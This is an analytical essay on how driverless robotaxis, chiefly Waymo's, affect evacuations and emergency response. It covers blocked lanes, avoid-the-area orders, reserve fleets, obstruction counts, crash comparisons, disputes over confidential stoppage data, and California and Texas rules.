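These jobs conflict. A car that leaves the area may have to join the only road out, where it takes up space that evacuees need. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a rider, so many of its cars on that road would be empty. It might be better to park them in side streets if the fire isn't heading that way. A passenger may also be travelling towards the danger to fetch a child. The car then has to refuse the destination without leaving the passenger on the kerb in the smoke.

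Clear roads probably matter most, because even a short blockage has a long effect on a road that is nearly full. Suppose two lanes lead out of a district and can carry 3,600 cars an hour, and 3,000 an hour want to leave. A robotaxi stops in one lane for 40 minutes, which halves the capacity to 1,800. The queue behind it grows to

(3,000 − 1,800) × 40/60 = 800 cars

Once somebody has moved the robotaxi, the road can carry only 600 more cars an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another 80 minutes to clear. If the robotaxi had blocked the lane for five minutes, the queue would have reached 100 cars and cleared in ten minutes.

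San Francisco's crews have often cleared a lane by getting into the driverless car blocking it and driving it away. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city warns regulators that cars without human controls, such as Zoox's car and Tesla's Cybercab, could do much more harm in an earthquake or very severe weather, because police and firefighters can move them only by towing. Tow trucks took hours to get through the crowds on July 4, and some streets might be impassable after an earthquake.

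### Telling the cars to stay away

San Francisco's dispatchers send robotaxi companies an avoid-the-area message to keep their cars away from an emergency. In March 2026 Waymo would not commit to feeding these messages directly into its software, so presumably an employee had to read each one and mark the area on a map before the cars could receive the new boundary over the mobile network and plan other routes.

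Each of these steps takes time. A car going 15 miles an hour covers a mile and a quarter in five minutes, so if it takes five minutes to turn a message into a boundary in the software, a car already within that distance and heading for the fire will probably reach it before the boundary takes effect. Neither the city nor the companies appear to have published how long the process takes in practice.

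The message did not solve the problem at the Grant Avenue fire during the blackout. A dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo in the street 21 minutes after the city sent its first message. SFMTA does not say whether the car drove in after the message or was already there. If it was already there, a boundary would not have moved it, because a boundary only keeps other cars out.

The city had faced the same problem in an earlier emergency, on Sunday, June 8, 2025. Between 3 and 7 p.m., it sent messages saying to avoid the area, but five hotline calls totalling 38 minutes got no effective response. Waymo acted only after Mayor Lurie sent a text, the first time that had been necessary.

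SFMTA does not name the emergency, but it was probably the protests against immigration raids. SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025) reported the next day that Waymo was suspending service in part of San Francisco. In Los Angeles, where protesters had set fire to at least five of its cars, Waymo removed its vehicles from downtown with police guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). So Waymo can clear a district at the authorities' request, though neither report gives the time it took.

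The five calls on June 8 averaged seven and a half minutes. The 31 calls during the blackout averaged five minutes, even though hundreds of cars were stopping that day. Five calls are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the hotline was already unreliable before the blackout overwhelmed it.

In December the mayor again served as the backup. From the Department of Emergency Management, he texted Waymo's co-chief executive the locations of stopped cars over about three hours, Mass Transit reports. This requires the mayor to have the right phone number, a working mobile network and time to send the locations. After an earthquake, he might have neither the network nor the time.

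Someone also has to decide when a message expires. SFMTA told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return before all the crews have left. A time limit that suits a kitchen fire could therefore let cars back into the path of a wildfire. SFMTA wants emergency officials to set the duration and extend it when necessary, which seems right because a company's staff can't tell from a distance whether a fire is out.

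In a wildfire, the danger area moves and may contain thousands of people. If the software treats the whole area as closed to driving, a car inside it may have no permitted route out. A message to stay away would also turn back a car going to collect someone with no other transport. For an evacuation, the city would need a way to specify which roads the cars may use in each direction and which trips may continue.

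### Residents who have no other car

The warning that leads an operator to withdraw its cars may also make residents want to leave. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on December 25, 2025, because of an official flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). The pause kept cars out of the water, but anyone who had planned to ride one to higher ground had to find another way.

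Passengers already on a trip usually fare better. CBT News reports that most active trips during the blackout finished before the cars went to a depot or pulled over. One exception was a passenger named Riva, whose car stopped a couple of blocks from his home. According to Fortune (2025), he tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then walked. Walking would not have been possible for a wheelchair user several miles from home as a fire approached.

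For now, few people in San Francisco depend on robotaxis alone. The city has buses, taxis and ride-hailing drivers, and SFMTA's emergency centre helps evacuate people who can't leave by themselves. Dependence would become a serious problem if robotaxis became so cheap and plentiful that households gave up their cars.

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, law professors Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) want many households to give up their private cars and use robotaxis instead. They point out that part of a private car's appeal is the belief that you could pack it and drive away from a hurricane. They argue that people will keep their cars unless regulation makes a robotaxi fleet equally dependable in an emergency.

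### A reserve fleet

A company has little commercial reason to keep spare cars for a rare evacuation. It adds cars until the next one would cost more than it earns. Suppose a spare car costs $60 a day to store, insure and maintain, and earns $300 on a day when every car is busy. It pays for itself if such days come at least once every five days. A car needed only for one evacuation in ten years would have to earn about $219,000 that day to cover its costs.

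Many states would not allow a robotaxi company to raise its fares that much in an emergency. In a declared emergency, California generally bars businesses from raising the prices of certain essential goods and services by more than 10 percent, which would limit the car's earnings to about $330. Walker Smith and Wansley acknowledge that exempting robotaxis from these limits would encourage companies to keep larger fleets. But people who expected to pay very high fares to escape a fire would not give up their own cars.

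They propose a reserve instead, similar to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which U.S. airlines commit aircraft to the government for emergencies. Emergency officials would decide how many vehicles the state needs, and regulators would divide that number among the companies by market share. The state could cover each company's losses on the extra cars. In an evacuation, officials could temporarily control where robotaxis go. Companies would have to prioritize ride requests from the evacuation zone and carry those passengers free, and the government would reimburse the companies.

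If 1,000 robotaxis each carried two people out on a 20-mile round trip that took an hour, they would move 2,000 people an hour, as many as 40 buses with 50 passengers each. The cars are electric, and the blackout cut the power at Waymo's own facilities, so they might not be able to recharge. If they started with enough charge for 100 miles, each car could make five trips, and the fleet could carry 10,000 people before it had to stop.

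Buses are therefore better for moving a crowd. Walker Smith and Wansley would let companies meet part of their duty with buses and human drivers. Robotaxis would be more useful for people who live scattered along hillside roads or can't walk to a bus stop. An empty robotaxi can also drive towards a fire without putting a driver at risk.

But a larger fleet means more cars that could stop in the road, so the reserve is worth paying for only if the cars can drive in a disaster. This is a good reason to hold the emergency simulations that Walker Smith and Wansley propose, in which companies would take part and which would audit both the number of available cars and the plans for using them. They ask, for example, whether robotaxis would still work if roads became one-way, thousands of officers were directing traffic by hand, debris or water covered the streets, and remote staff were overwhelmed.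 Robotaxis have already had trouble with most of these conditions on a much smaller scale.

### Evacuations on a computer

Some computer models suggest that automated cars could be very useful in evacuations. *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025) modelled rural evacuations in which shared automated cars pick up one group of people after another, and compared seven scenarios in which a disaster has closed some roads. The shared cars drove further on average, but the road network cleared much sooner than when all evacuees used their own vehicles.

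The researchers assumed that departures follow an S-curve, in which a few people leave early, most leave in the middle and the rest trickle out. Such curves often have the form

n(t) = N / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *n(t)* is the number of cars that have left by time *t*, *N* the total, *m* the midpoint and *k* a measure of how tightly the departures bunch together. The busiest moment is the midpoint, when cars leave at a rate of N × k / 4. With 6,000 cars and a *k* of 2 per hour, that is 3,000 cars an hour, the flow in the two-lane example. A robotaxi that blocks a lane at that moment does far more harm than one that stops at the beginning.

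The automated cars' advantage also depends largely on the model's assumption that they could reroute around a blockage while human-driven vehicles could not. But real drivers turn round when they see a blocked road, and many have navigation apps, so the model probably underestimates how well they would do.

It may also make automated cars look better than they are. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. During the blackout, 829 of them made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A car needs a message over a working network to avoid a closure that its sensors can't detect yet, and Axios reports that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. The events of June 8 and Grant Avenue are also evidence against any model in which every car obeys the authorities at once.

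None of this shows that automated cars would slow an evacuation. A city could learn more from a model that gave each car a small chance of stopping in its lane and varied how long it stayed there. On a road with one outbound lane and 1,200 cars an hour, a two-minute stop holds up 40 cars. If 500 robotaxis used that road and one in 50 stopped for two minutes, at different times, they would block it for 20 minutes in total. If each stopped robotaxi needed a tow truck, people might have to abandon the road.

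### Plans that grow with the fleet

In February 2026, San Francisco asked the state to require robotaxi companies to plan for disasters. Two weeks later, Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management told supervisors that she lay awake thinking about "how do we integrate this new technology into our emergency response," KQED reported.

Under the city's request, each company would write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet, consider how its cars had performed in real emergencies, and consult the affected public agencies about the draft. It would update the plan as it added cars or expanded into new areas. The agencies could ask it to test the plan in exercises. Local authorities could obtain data on the number, length and location of its cars' stoppages.

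San Francisco wants the requirements to grow with the fleet because the risk does. A network outage can stop 1,000 cars as easily as 100, but the city won't have ten times as many tow trucks or police officers. Fire is a particular concern because much of the city burned after the 1906 earthquake, and SFMTA expects another large earthquake to break gas pipes and destroy roads that evacuees and emergency vehicles need. It wants companies to show that they can quickly move their cars off evacuation and emergency routes.

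In a *tabletop exercise*, the people who would manage an emergency talk through a hypothetical one together. This is a cheap way to find out who calls whom and what happens if nobody answers, but participants can only guess what the cars would do. An exercise based on June 8 might have exposed the weakness of Waymo's hotline six months before the blackout.

On-road exercises can test that. A city could close a few blocks at night, switch off the signals and have officers direct cars the wrong way up a street. Such a test would be expensive and could involve only a few dozen cars, too few to overload the remote staff, but the operator could add hundreds of artificial requests to the staff's queue during the exercise.

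SFMTA notes that planners often base tabletop exercises on reviews of real events. To review the blackout, they would need to know where the Waymos stopped and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. The city suggests that its staff and the companies review this data together to look for patterns, such as a depot too close to an essential city facility.

Two weeks before the city's request, Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for this proceeding. Waymo pointed to its own preparations, including a team of incident managers who are on duty around the clock and have more than 100 years of combined experience in public safety. That experience is valuable, but Waymo gave no target for how quickly the team should clear a road and offered no joint exercise. An outsider can't judge from the description whether the team could cope with an earthquake.

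Some cooperation has begun without a mandate. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles was talking to Waymo and other companies about their emergency response. According to SFCTA, supervisors at the March hearing asked Waymo and city agencies to help the county's transportation authority and its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County use a federal grant to draw up disaster plans. But San Francisco wants the state to require these plans because it has found that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision.

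The California Public Utilities Commission did not take up the request in its September 2026 proposal. The draft covers exemptions from vehicle rules, reinstatement of permits, disclosure of operational design domains, airports and purpose-built cars, but has no section on disaster plans. The commission left the proceeding open, so it could still add disaster plans.

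## How often robotaxis obstruct emergencies, and compared with what

San Francisco wants disaster plans partly because robotaxis already get in its crews' way on ordinary days. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. In July 2026 federal regulators described a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, but that description doesn't show how frequent the interference is. Fire officers and residents report some of the cases. The operators could count nearly all of them but keep most of their figures confidential.

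### San Francisco's counts

The fire department's reports are the best-known count. Firehouse reported 39 of them between January 1 and June 2023. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the slides that city officials showed state regulators on August 7, put the year's total at about 50 by that day. Mission Local reported 55 as of August 8.

Each report is an officer's account of a driverless car interfering with the crew or its equipment. The incidents vary widely in seriousness, but each counts as one report. In May 2023, a car kept firefighters from leaving their station for a dumpster fire that turned out not to need them. On June 5, a car delayed an engine leaving on an urgent call.

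Crews who are busy or who get past the car in a few seconds probably don't file a report, so the count is too low. But the rise during 2023 may partly reflect more frequent reporting. Mission Local found that the vast majority of the 55 reports dated from May or later, when the companies were expanding and the state was preparing to vote on letting them charge for rides across the city. The fire chief opposed that expansion. In June her department renamed the reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", which may have reminded officers to file them.

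The city's count that summer was much larger. Nicholson and colleagues wrote that almost 600 incidents had been reported to the city since driverless service began, "likely a fraction of actual incidents". They were answering a question about unexpected stops of every kind, so the figure is not a count of blocked emergencies. It is unclear whether city staff had counted repeated calls about the same car as one incident, as they later did for the blackout.

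By February 2024 the fire department was recording fewer obstructions. *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*, a Verge article citing the San Francisco Chronicle, attributes most of the drop to Cruise having taken its cars off the road. The drop is therefore not evidence that the remaining cars had improved.

The newest figure is from July 2026, when Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal documents about such incidents (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). An officer writes each document and sends it to a deputy chief, who raises it with the company. Elias also described fire engines ending up nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped.

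The counts of 31 and 55 are not directly comparable. The department already had 55 reports in 2023, so the 31 must cover a shorter period or a different kind of document. If officers wrote all 31 in 2026, that is about five a month, compared with about seven a month in early 2023. If the 31 cover the three years since the old count ended, that is less than one a month. The city now has more than twice as many robotaxis as in 2023, so either rate might mean fewer obstructions per car, but the second would be a far bigger improvement.

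SFMTA found six incidents on the Saturday before the blackout, which gives a rough idea of an ordinary weekend day. Of the 42 incidents on the day of the blackout, reports of 32 came from calls to 311 and only three from the fire department's leadership. Such counts depend heavily on whether residents call.

### Austin's dashboard

Austin publishes its count on a dashboard that city staff normally update every Monday. According to the city's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff compile the count from 311 requests and reports from other city departments. They don't verify the reports, and they leave out incidents that people post only on social media.

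Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counted 172 incidents involving Waymo between July 2024 and early March 2026. Austin classed 58 of them, about a third, as safety issues. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 230 incidents for all companies since 2023, and The Austin Chronicle later reported 248. These totals mix collisions and near misses with blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers, so they can't be used as a count of obstructed emergencies.

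Companies must report collisions to the federal government, which provides a second count to check the city's dashboard against. The city recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while the Texas Tribune found fewer than two dozen in the federal figures for Austin. If the federal number was close to 20, the city recorded only about one in ten. Many of the others were probably too minor for anyone to phone in. A blocked fire engine is more likely to reach the city's records, since the crew works for the city, but there is no second count to show how many of these incidents are missing.

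Atlanta, Phoenix and Los Angeles don't seem to publish anything comparable.

### From counts to rates

A fire chief would want to know how many emergency responses a robotaxi obstructs. San Francisco's figures for 2023 allow a rough estimate. The department answered about 160,000 calls a year, or 96,000 between January 1 and August 7, and its officers wrote about 50 reports in that time:

50 / 96,000 ≈ 1 in 1,900

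The real rate was higher because some incidents went unreported. The rate also depends on how many cars are on the road. According to Connecticut Public (2023), nearly 500 self-driving cars, some with safety drivers, were on the city's streets each day that August. Ten times as many cars behaving the same way would obstruct about one call in 190, or more than two a day.

Obstructions per mile would be a better measure for comparing operators, software versions or human drivers. In Austin, the 172 reports work out at about two a week. Nicole Cobler of Axios told Texas Standard that Waymo had about 300 cars there. If they drove as much as the company's average car, roughly 1,300 miles a week, the fleet covered about 400,000 miles a week. That gives one reported incident of any kind every 200,000 miles, and one classed as a safety issue every 600,000. Waymo started in Austin with far fewer cars,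 so its mileage was lower and the rate of reports per mile must have been higher. A better estimate would require the Austin fleet's monthly mileage and a separate count of the incidents that held up responders.

The same calculation isn't possible for San Francisco. Hubbard's figure of 33.3 million miles for the third quarter of 2026 covers the whole state, and the fire department's 31 documents have no public dates.

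Waymo prefers to count encounters with emergency vehicles. According to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, a spokesperson said the cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California and interact "appropriately" in the overwhelming majority of cases. The figure needs caution because the site is a weak source (a companion article has a fictional byline). It would mean an encounter about every 50 miles, which is plausible only if the count includes every ambulance that passes on the other side of the road. If 99.9 percent of those encounters went well, there would still be 50 a week that did not. Without a definition of "appropriately", nobody can tell whether the number of failures is closer to five a week or 500.

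The most useful measure would be the minutes of delay to emergency crews, but it is also the hardest to obtain. How long a robotaxi stands still doesn't show how long it delayed a crew. In July 2023, a Cruise car stayed beside a fire engine for about 30 minutes while the crew worked, which may not have delayed them at all. A truck that reverses out of a blocked street and takes another route may lose two minutes that nobody records. Austin battalion chief Matt Holmes could say only that responders had waved at some Waymos for "several minutes", while the traffic light went through several cycles.

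A fire engine's delay is its actual travel time minus the time the same trip would normally take at that hour. Dispatchers record when an engine leaves and arrives, and robotaxi operators know where each car stopped and for how long. Most of the delays could be worked out by combining these records, but nobody currently has both sets.

### Human drivers block fire engines too

Human drivers also obstruct emergency vehicles when they freeze, pull to the wrong side or double-park outside a fire station, but there seems to be no count of how often this happens. San Francisco's officers had a named report for robotaxis that got in their way, but they apparently have none for delivery vans.

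Crash figures are easier to find, but they leave out drivers who block a fire engine without hitting it. Live in the Future gives an estimate, which it attributes to the National Safety Council, of about 60,000 crashes involving emergency vehicles a year in the United States. That would be one for every 53 million miles Americans drive. The estimate presumably includes crashes in which a police car hit a tree or an ambulance driver was at fault.

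Traffic tickets are another possible source of data on how often drivers obstruct responders. In California, a driver who fails to yield to a siren faces a $490 fine, and NHTSA mentions jail as a possible penalty for drivers who impede responders. But a crew on its way to a fire can't stop to have a driver ticketed, so tickets would miss most cases.

Human drivers surely cause far more obstructions in total, because they do nearly all the driving. In the four areas where Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, people drove about 222 billion miles and Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million. At the same rate per mile, human drivers would obstruct about 4,400 emergencies for every one that a Waymo obstructed. The Texas Tribune compared 15,872 crashes of all vehicles in Travis County in 2024 with the two robotaxi collisions on Austin's dashboard, without accounting for how little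 the robotaxis drove.

Cameras on fire engines and ambulances would allow a fair comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they record 1,000 delays in a year, and that robotaxis make up 1 percent of traffic but cause 20 of the delays, twice their share. If a human driver typically delays the crew by 15 seconds and a robotaxi by three minutes, robotaxis cause 60 of the 305 minutes lost, or about 20 percent. A human driver who blocks an engine usually moves once somebody shouts, so the difference in duration may matter more than the difference in frequency.

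### The crash record

Operators reply that their cars prevent far more harm than they cause. According to a Verge article, Waymo says that in driving up to December 2025, its cars had a 92 percent lower rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and an 82 percent lower rate of crashes with any injury. Its researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025.

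Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent work is stronger evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

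Such a study is difficult because companies report almost every scrape, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Eric Teoh and his team at IIHS started with the reports that companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. Then they judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if somebody had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them while driverless.

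That is 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, compared with about four per million for human drivers. Chance could shift a count of 64 by about a quarter either way, but even at the high end, Waymo's rate would be about 60 percent below the human rate. The team's judgement of which crashes people would report is a bigger source of uncertainty. However, the rates would be equal only if the team had wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely.

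The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. The data end in 2024, before the fleet grew to its present size. They can't show how other companies compare, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Waymo's crash record is therefore probably much better than that of human drivers, but the fire department's complaints can also be true. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found fewer of the risks that come with human drivers but new disruption for emergency crews. These studies count crashes, so they omit delays such as an ambulance waiting three minutes behind a stationary robotaxi. Some of the caution that prevents crashes may also cause obstructions, because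 a car that stops whenever its software is unsure will block more streets.

### What a few minutes can cost

The clearest evidence on delay concerns cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping. Live in the Future repeats the American Heart Association's widely quoted estimate that survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without defibrillation, an electric shock that can restart the heart. For a patient whose heart would respond to a shock, a three-minute delay could reduce a fair chance of survival to a poor one. Chest compressions from a bystander slow the decline.

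Fire can grow even faster. Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, used the rule of thumb that a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, it would be eight times as large after three minutes, though a fire in a closed room may run short of air first.

Most ambulance calls are much less urgent. Live in the Future gives about 350,000 cardiac arrests outside hospitals a year in the United States and 60.3 million ambulance activations, so roughly one activation in 170 is for a cardiac arrest. Only about one patient in ten survives. Even if every blocked ambulance arrived too late for a patient who would have lived, that comes to

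1/170 × 1/10 = 1/1,700

or one extra death from cardiac arrest for every 1,700 ambulances blocked. An ambulance with its siren on is more likely than average to be heading for a cardiac arrest, so the true risk could be a few times higher. The estimate also leaves out strokes, severe bleeding and fires. On the other hand, most blocks are too short to remove a patient's whole chance, and another crew often gets there first.

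A few dozen reported obstructions a year would therefore be unlikely to cause a death that anyone could trace to them. In June 2023 Nicholson acknowledged that robotaxis had not yet killed or injured anybody by getting in the way. Two months later, the ambulance crew on Harrison Street said a delay had contributed to a patient's death, but Cruise disputed this. No investigation appears to have firmly attributed a death to an obstruction since. That is weak reassurance, because most people whose hearts stop die even when the ambulance is on time, so a death caused by a robotaxi would be hard to distinguish from the others.

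Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents a serious-injury crash about every eight days, or some 45 a year. If that is roughly right, the crashes avoided very probably outweigh the harm from obstructions on ordinary days. Fewer injuries also mean fewer ambulance calls. But the comparison would be different in an earthquake, when hundreds of cars could block streets while many patients waited. The safety benefit also doesn't justify the obstructions, since a car can clear an intersection for a fire engine without becoming more likely to hit a pedestrian.

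### Whether a stop in the street is a trade secret

San Francisco could work out much of this from the stoppage data in Waymo's quarterly reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, but the company claims the data are confidential.

The dispute is older than the reporting rule. Firehouse describes a court-approved deal in 2021 between Waymo and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that let companies black out most details of crash reports and of how they handle emergencies. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reports an order in Waymo's favour in February 2022, probably in the same dispute. The unnamed party that requested the records never joined the case, which seems to have been a key factor in the ruling, so the order is a poor guide to how a contested case would go.

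In 2023, Nicholson and colleagues showed regulators two pages of Cruise's answers to federal questions, both with the figures blacked out. One page covered how often the company had to retrieve its cars, and the other covered how long its staff took to respond.

In February 2026, two weeks after Waymo released its total for the blackout, SFMTA asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for any stop on a public road. It also wants a list of the data companies must normally make public, so the city doesn't have to argue over each request. SFMTA fears a repeat of its experience with ride-hailing companies, which have fought similar disclosures for more than a decade.

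Waymo has a reasonable case for protecting some of its data on stops. A rival could use a detailed map of them to learn where the software performs poorly and how fast it is improving, and the exact time and address of a stop might reveal where a passenger was going. Neither concern justifies withholding monthly totals for each neighbourhood, or the number of stops that blocked a fire station. Anyone on the pavement can see where a single car has stopped, though the full set of locations is harder to collect. Waymo already volunteers the mileage figures that make favourable crash comparisons possible, and the city is asking for similar openness about stops, where the numbers are less flattering.

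The California Public Utilities Commission does not appear to have ruled on San Francisco's request for the stoppage data, which is part of an open rulemaking. Meanwhile, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff approved the expansion of Waymo's service into more of Northern and Southern California on August 14. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. Staff replied that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles and that broader policy belonged in the rulemaking.

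## Rules for robotaxis in emergencies

No single authority in the United States is responsible for a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, so cities that raise safety concerns are often told that the problem is another agency's job. When San Diego's transit agency warned that stalled Waymos could block its trolleys, the utilities commission's staff replied that road safety was another department's responsibility.

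### Who can order what

The federal government sets safety standards for the design of vehicles and can make companies recall defective ones. States decide which drivers, and therefore which driverless cars, may use their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. Cities send fire engines and direct traffic at emergencies, but they can't refuse, limit or withdraw either permit.

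On July 30, 2026, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, exempted Zoox's purpose-built car from parts of eight federal standards, including those for windshield wipers and rear visibility. According to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026), Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of the cars a year for two years. The company still needs state permits before it can launch a commercial service (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). It does not need San Francisco's approval, although the city's fire crews will have to deal with any Zoox car that stops in their way.

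This division worked well enough when the vehicle and the driver were separate. The federal government held carmakers responsible for defects such as faulty brakes, while states penalised motorists for offences such as running a red light. In a robotaxi the driver is part of the vehicle, so failing to make way for an ambulance is both a design problem and a driving offence.

### Answering responders' calls

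The most precise duties now in force come from a California law passed in 2024 as part of AB 1777. They took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), an operator must staff a free emergency line whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. A person who knows what the company's cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a responder standing beside it reach a person within 30 seconds.

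During the December blackout, San Francisco's calls to Waymo averaged five minutes, most of it on hold. The law would have made nearly all of that waiting illegal. It makes no exception for disasters, so if ten dispatchers call in the same half minute, the company needs ten people free to answer.

California's 30-second limit covers only the time to answer a call. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or move it as the responder directs, but the law sets no deadline for doing so, and a company could take five minutes to move each car and still comply. In Dallas, where California's law doesn't apply, an assistant was on the speaker for much of the time a deputy constable spent trying to clear the street. A limit on the time to clear the lane would better match what fire crews need, though an operator couldn't always meet it if the car had to wait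 for a tow truck.

The law's main enforcement tool is the permit. The DMV cannot renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a larger operational design domain, unless the company certifies that it complies fully. This gives a company that wants to expand a strong incentive to comply, but it relies on the company to report its own compliance accurately. Neither Waymo nor the state appears to have published answering times since July, although city dispatchers could easily record them, as they did in December.

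Firefighters can also scan a QR code on a Waymo to tell the company that the vehicle is in the way. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco that "it does work at times, but other times, it doesn't."

### Leaving an area on order

AB 1777 also turned San Francisco's avoid-the-area messages into orders. An emergency official identifies the place by address, intersection or coordinates and states how long the order will last. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials can extend the order. When an official asks a company to set up this process, the company has 30 business days to do so.

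The California DMV's April announcement of the rules describes the duty more strictly than the regulation does. The announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states that cars may not enter the area, that any car already inside must leave, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or a suspension. The adopted text, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the company to certify only that it will issue the direction within two minutes.

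The California DMV changed its draft after commenters objected that it went further than the law, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company that sends the instruction on time has therefore arguably complied with the two-minute rule, even if one of its cars still drives into the fire scene. The department could still restrict the company's permit on the ground that the cars were unsafe.

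An order also can't move a car that is stuck, as the Waymo on Grant Avenue seems to have been during the blackout. The law is more useful for cars that have not yet arrived. At 15 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in two minutes, so an order issued early enough should turn back most of the cars heading for a fire.

There is no public record of a penalty for violating an area order. Officials have had the power to issue these orders for only a few months, and nobody outside the companies and dispatch centres can tell how often cars have violated them.

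### Letting responders move the car

If a car has controls that let a person take over, the operator must give police and firefighters access to those controls in an emergency and train them to use them. In April 2023, Waymo refused to let a San Francisco crew move a car with a sleeping passenger in it. The law would now forbid that refusal if the car was in the way of an emergency. The law covers "law enforcement and firefighters", so it doesn't clearly include paramedics who work for a separate ambulance service.

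The rule doesn't require the car to have such controls. Zoox's car and Tesla's Cybercab lack them, so responders depend on a remote worker to move the car, which requires a working network. The split of authority matters most here, because a federal exemption allows a car without a steering wheel onto the market, and the city loses its quickest way of clearing the street but can't require the company to put the wheel back. The state can refuse a permit, but so far it has written rules that accommodate cars both with and without steering wheels.

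### Filing plans and reporting stops

California operators must also file a *first responder interaction plan* and update it every year. According to Inside Global Tech, the plan must cover how responders should deal with the car in emergencies and traffic stops, including how to get it off the road. In their permit applications, operators must certify that they monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and describe what the cars do if the link fails.

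According to Bensley's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have emergency plans too, as well as a state licence, and the new rules give the public a way to complain and the state stronger powers to intervene. The legislature passed the law in 2025, before the blocked ambulance in Austin and the Dallas explosion, although Bensley presents it as a reaction to them. The licensing requirement took effect only in 2026. No suspension of a robotaxi company under the new rules seems to have become public.

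These plans mostly explain how to handle a single car. San Francisco also wants plans for clearing a whole fleet after an earthquake, but the California Public Utilities Commission left them out of its September proposal. The commission's rulemaking is still open on this and on the city's request to see stoppage data.

Operators already report two-minute stoppages to the commission, and they must now also send the DMV a quarterly summary of "vehicle immobilizations". The first summary had to cover the first full quarter after the rules took effect, probably July to September 2026. The reporting rule doesn't require the DMV to publish these summaries.

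The department can also investigate a single incident if a city or a member of the public makes a credible report, or if a video appears online. It can ask the company for the car's coordinates, software version and video, and for a list of all similar incidents. If the company doesn't respond, its permit can be suspended. The department can therefore get nearly all the information San Francisco has spent years asking for, but the city still depends on the department to request it.

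### Why a traffic ticket doesn't fit

California's traffic law is written for cars with human drivers. An officer who stops a car for blocking a fire engine tickets the driver, and a robotaxi has no driver to ticket. Parking tickets go to the car's registered owner, so San Francisco could fine Waymo for parking beside a fire hydrant but not for driving over a fire hose. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the city gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with $957,008 in fines.

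Better legal wording can solve part of this problem. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so police can ticket the owner. But the penalties are still designed for individuals. The parking fines came to about $115 each, or roughly $50 a month for each of about 1,000 cars, which is a minor business expense. Licence points are also hard to apply to a fleet. A Californian who collects four points in a year can lose their licence. If one company's software counted as a single driver, a fleet of 1,000 cars might reach that limit within days, even if each car drove better than most people.

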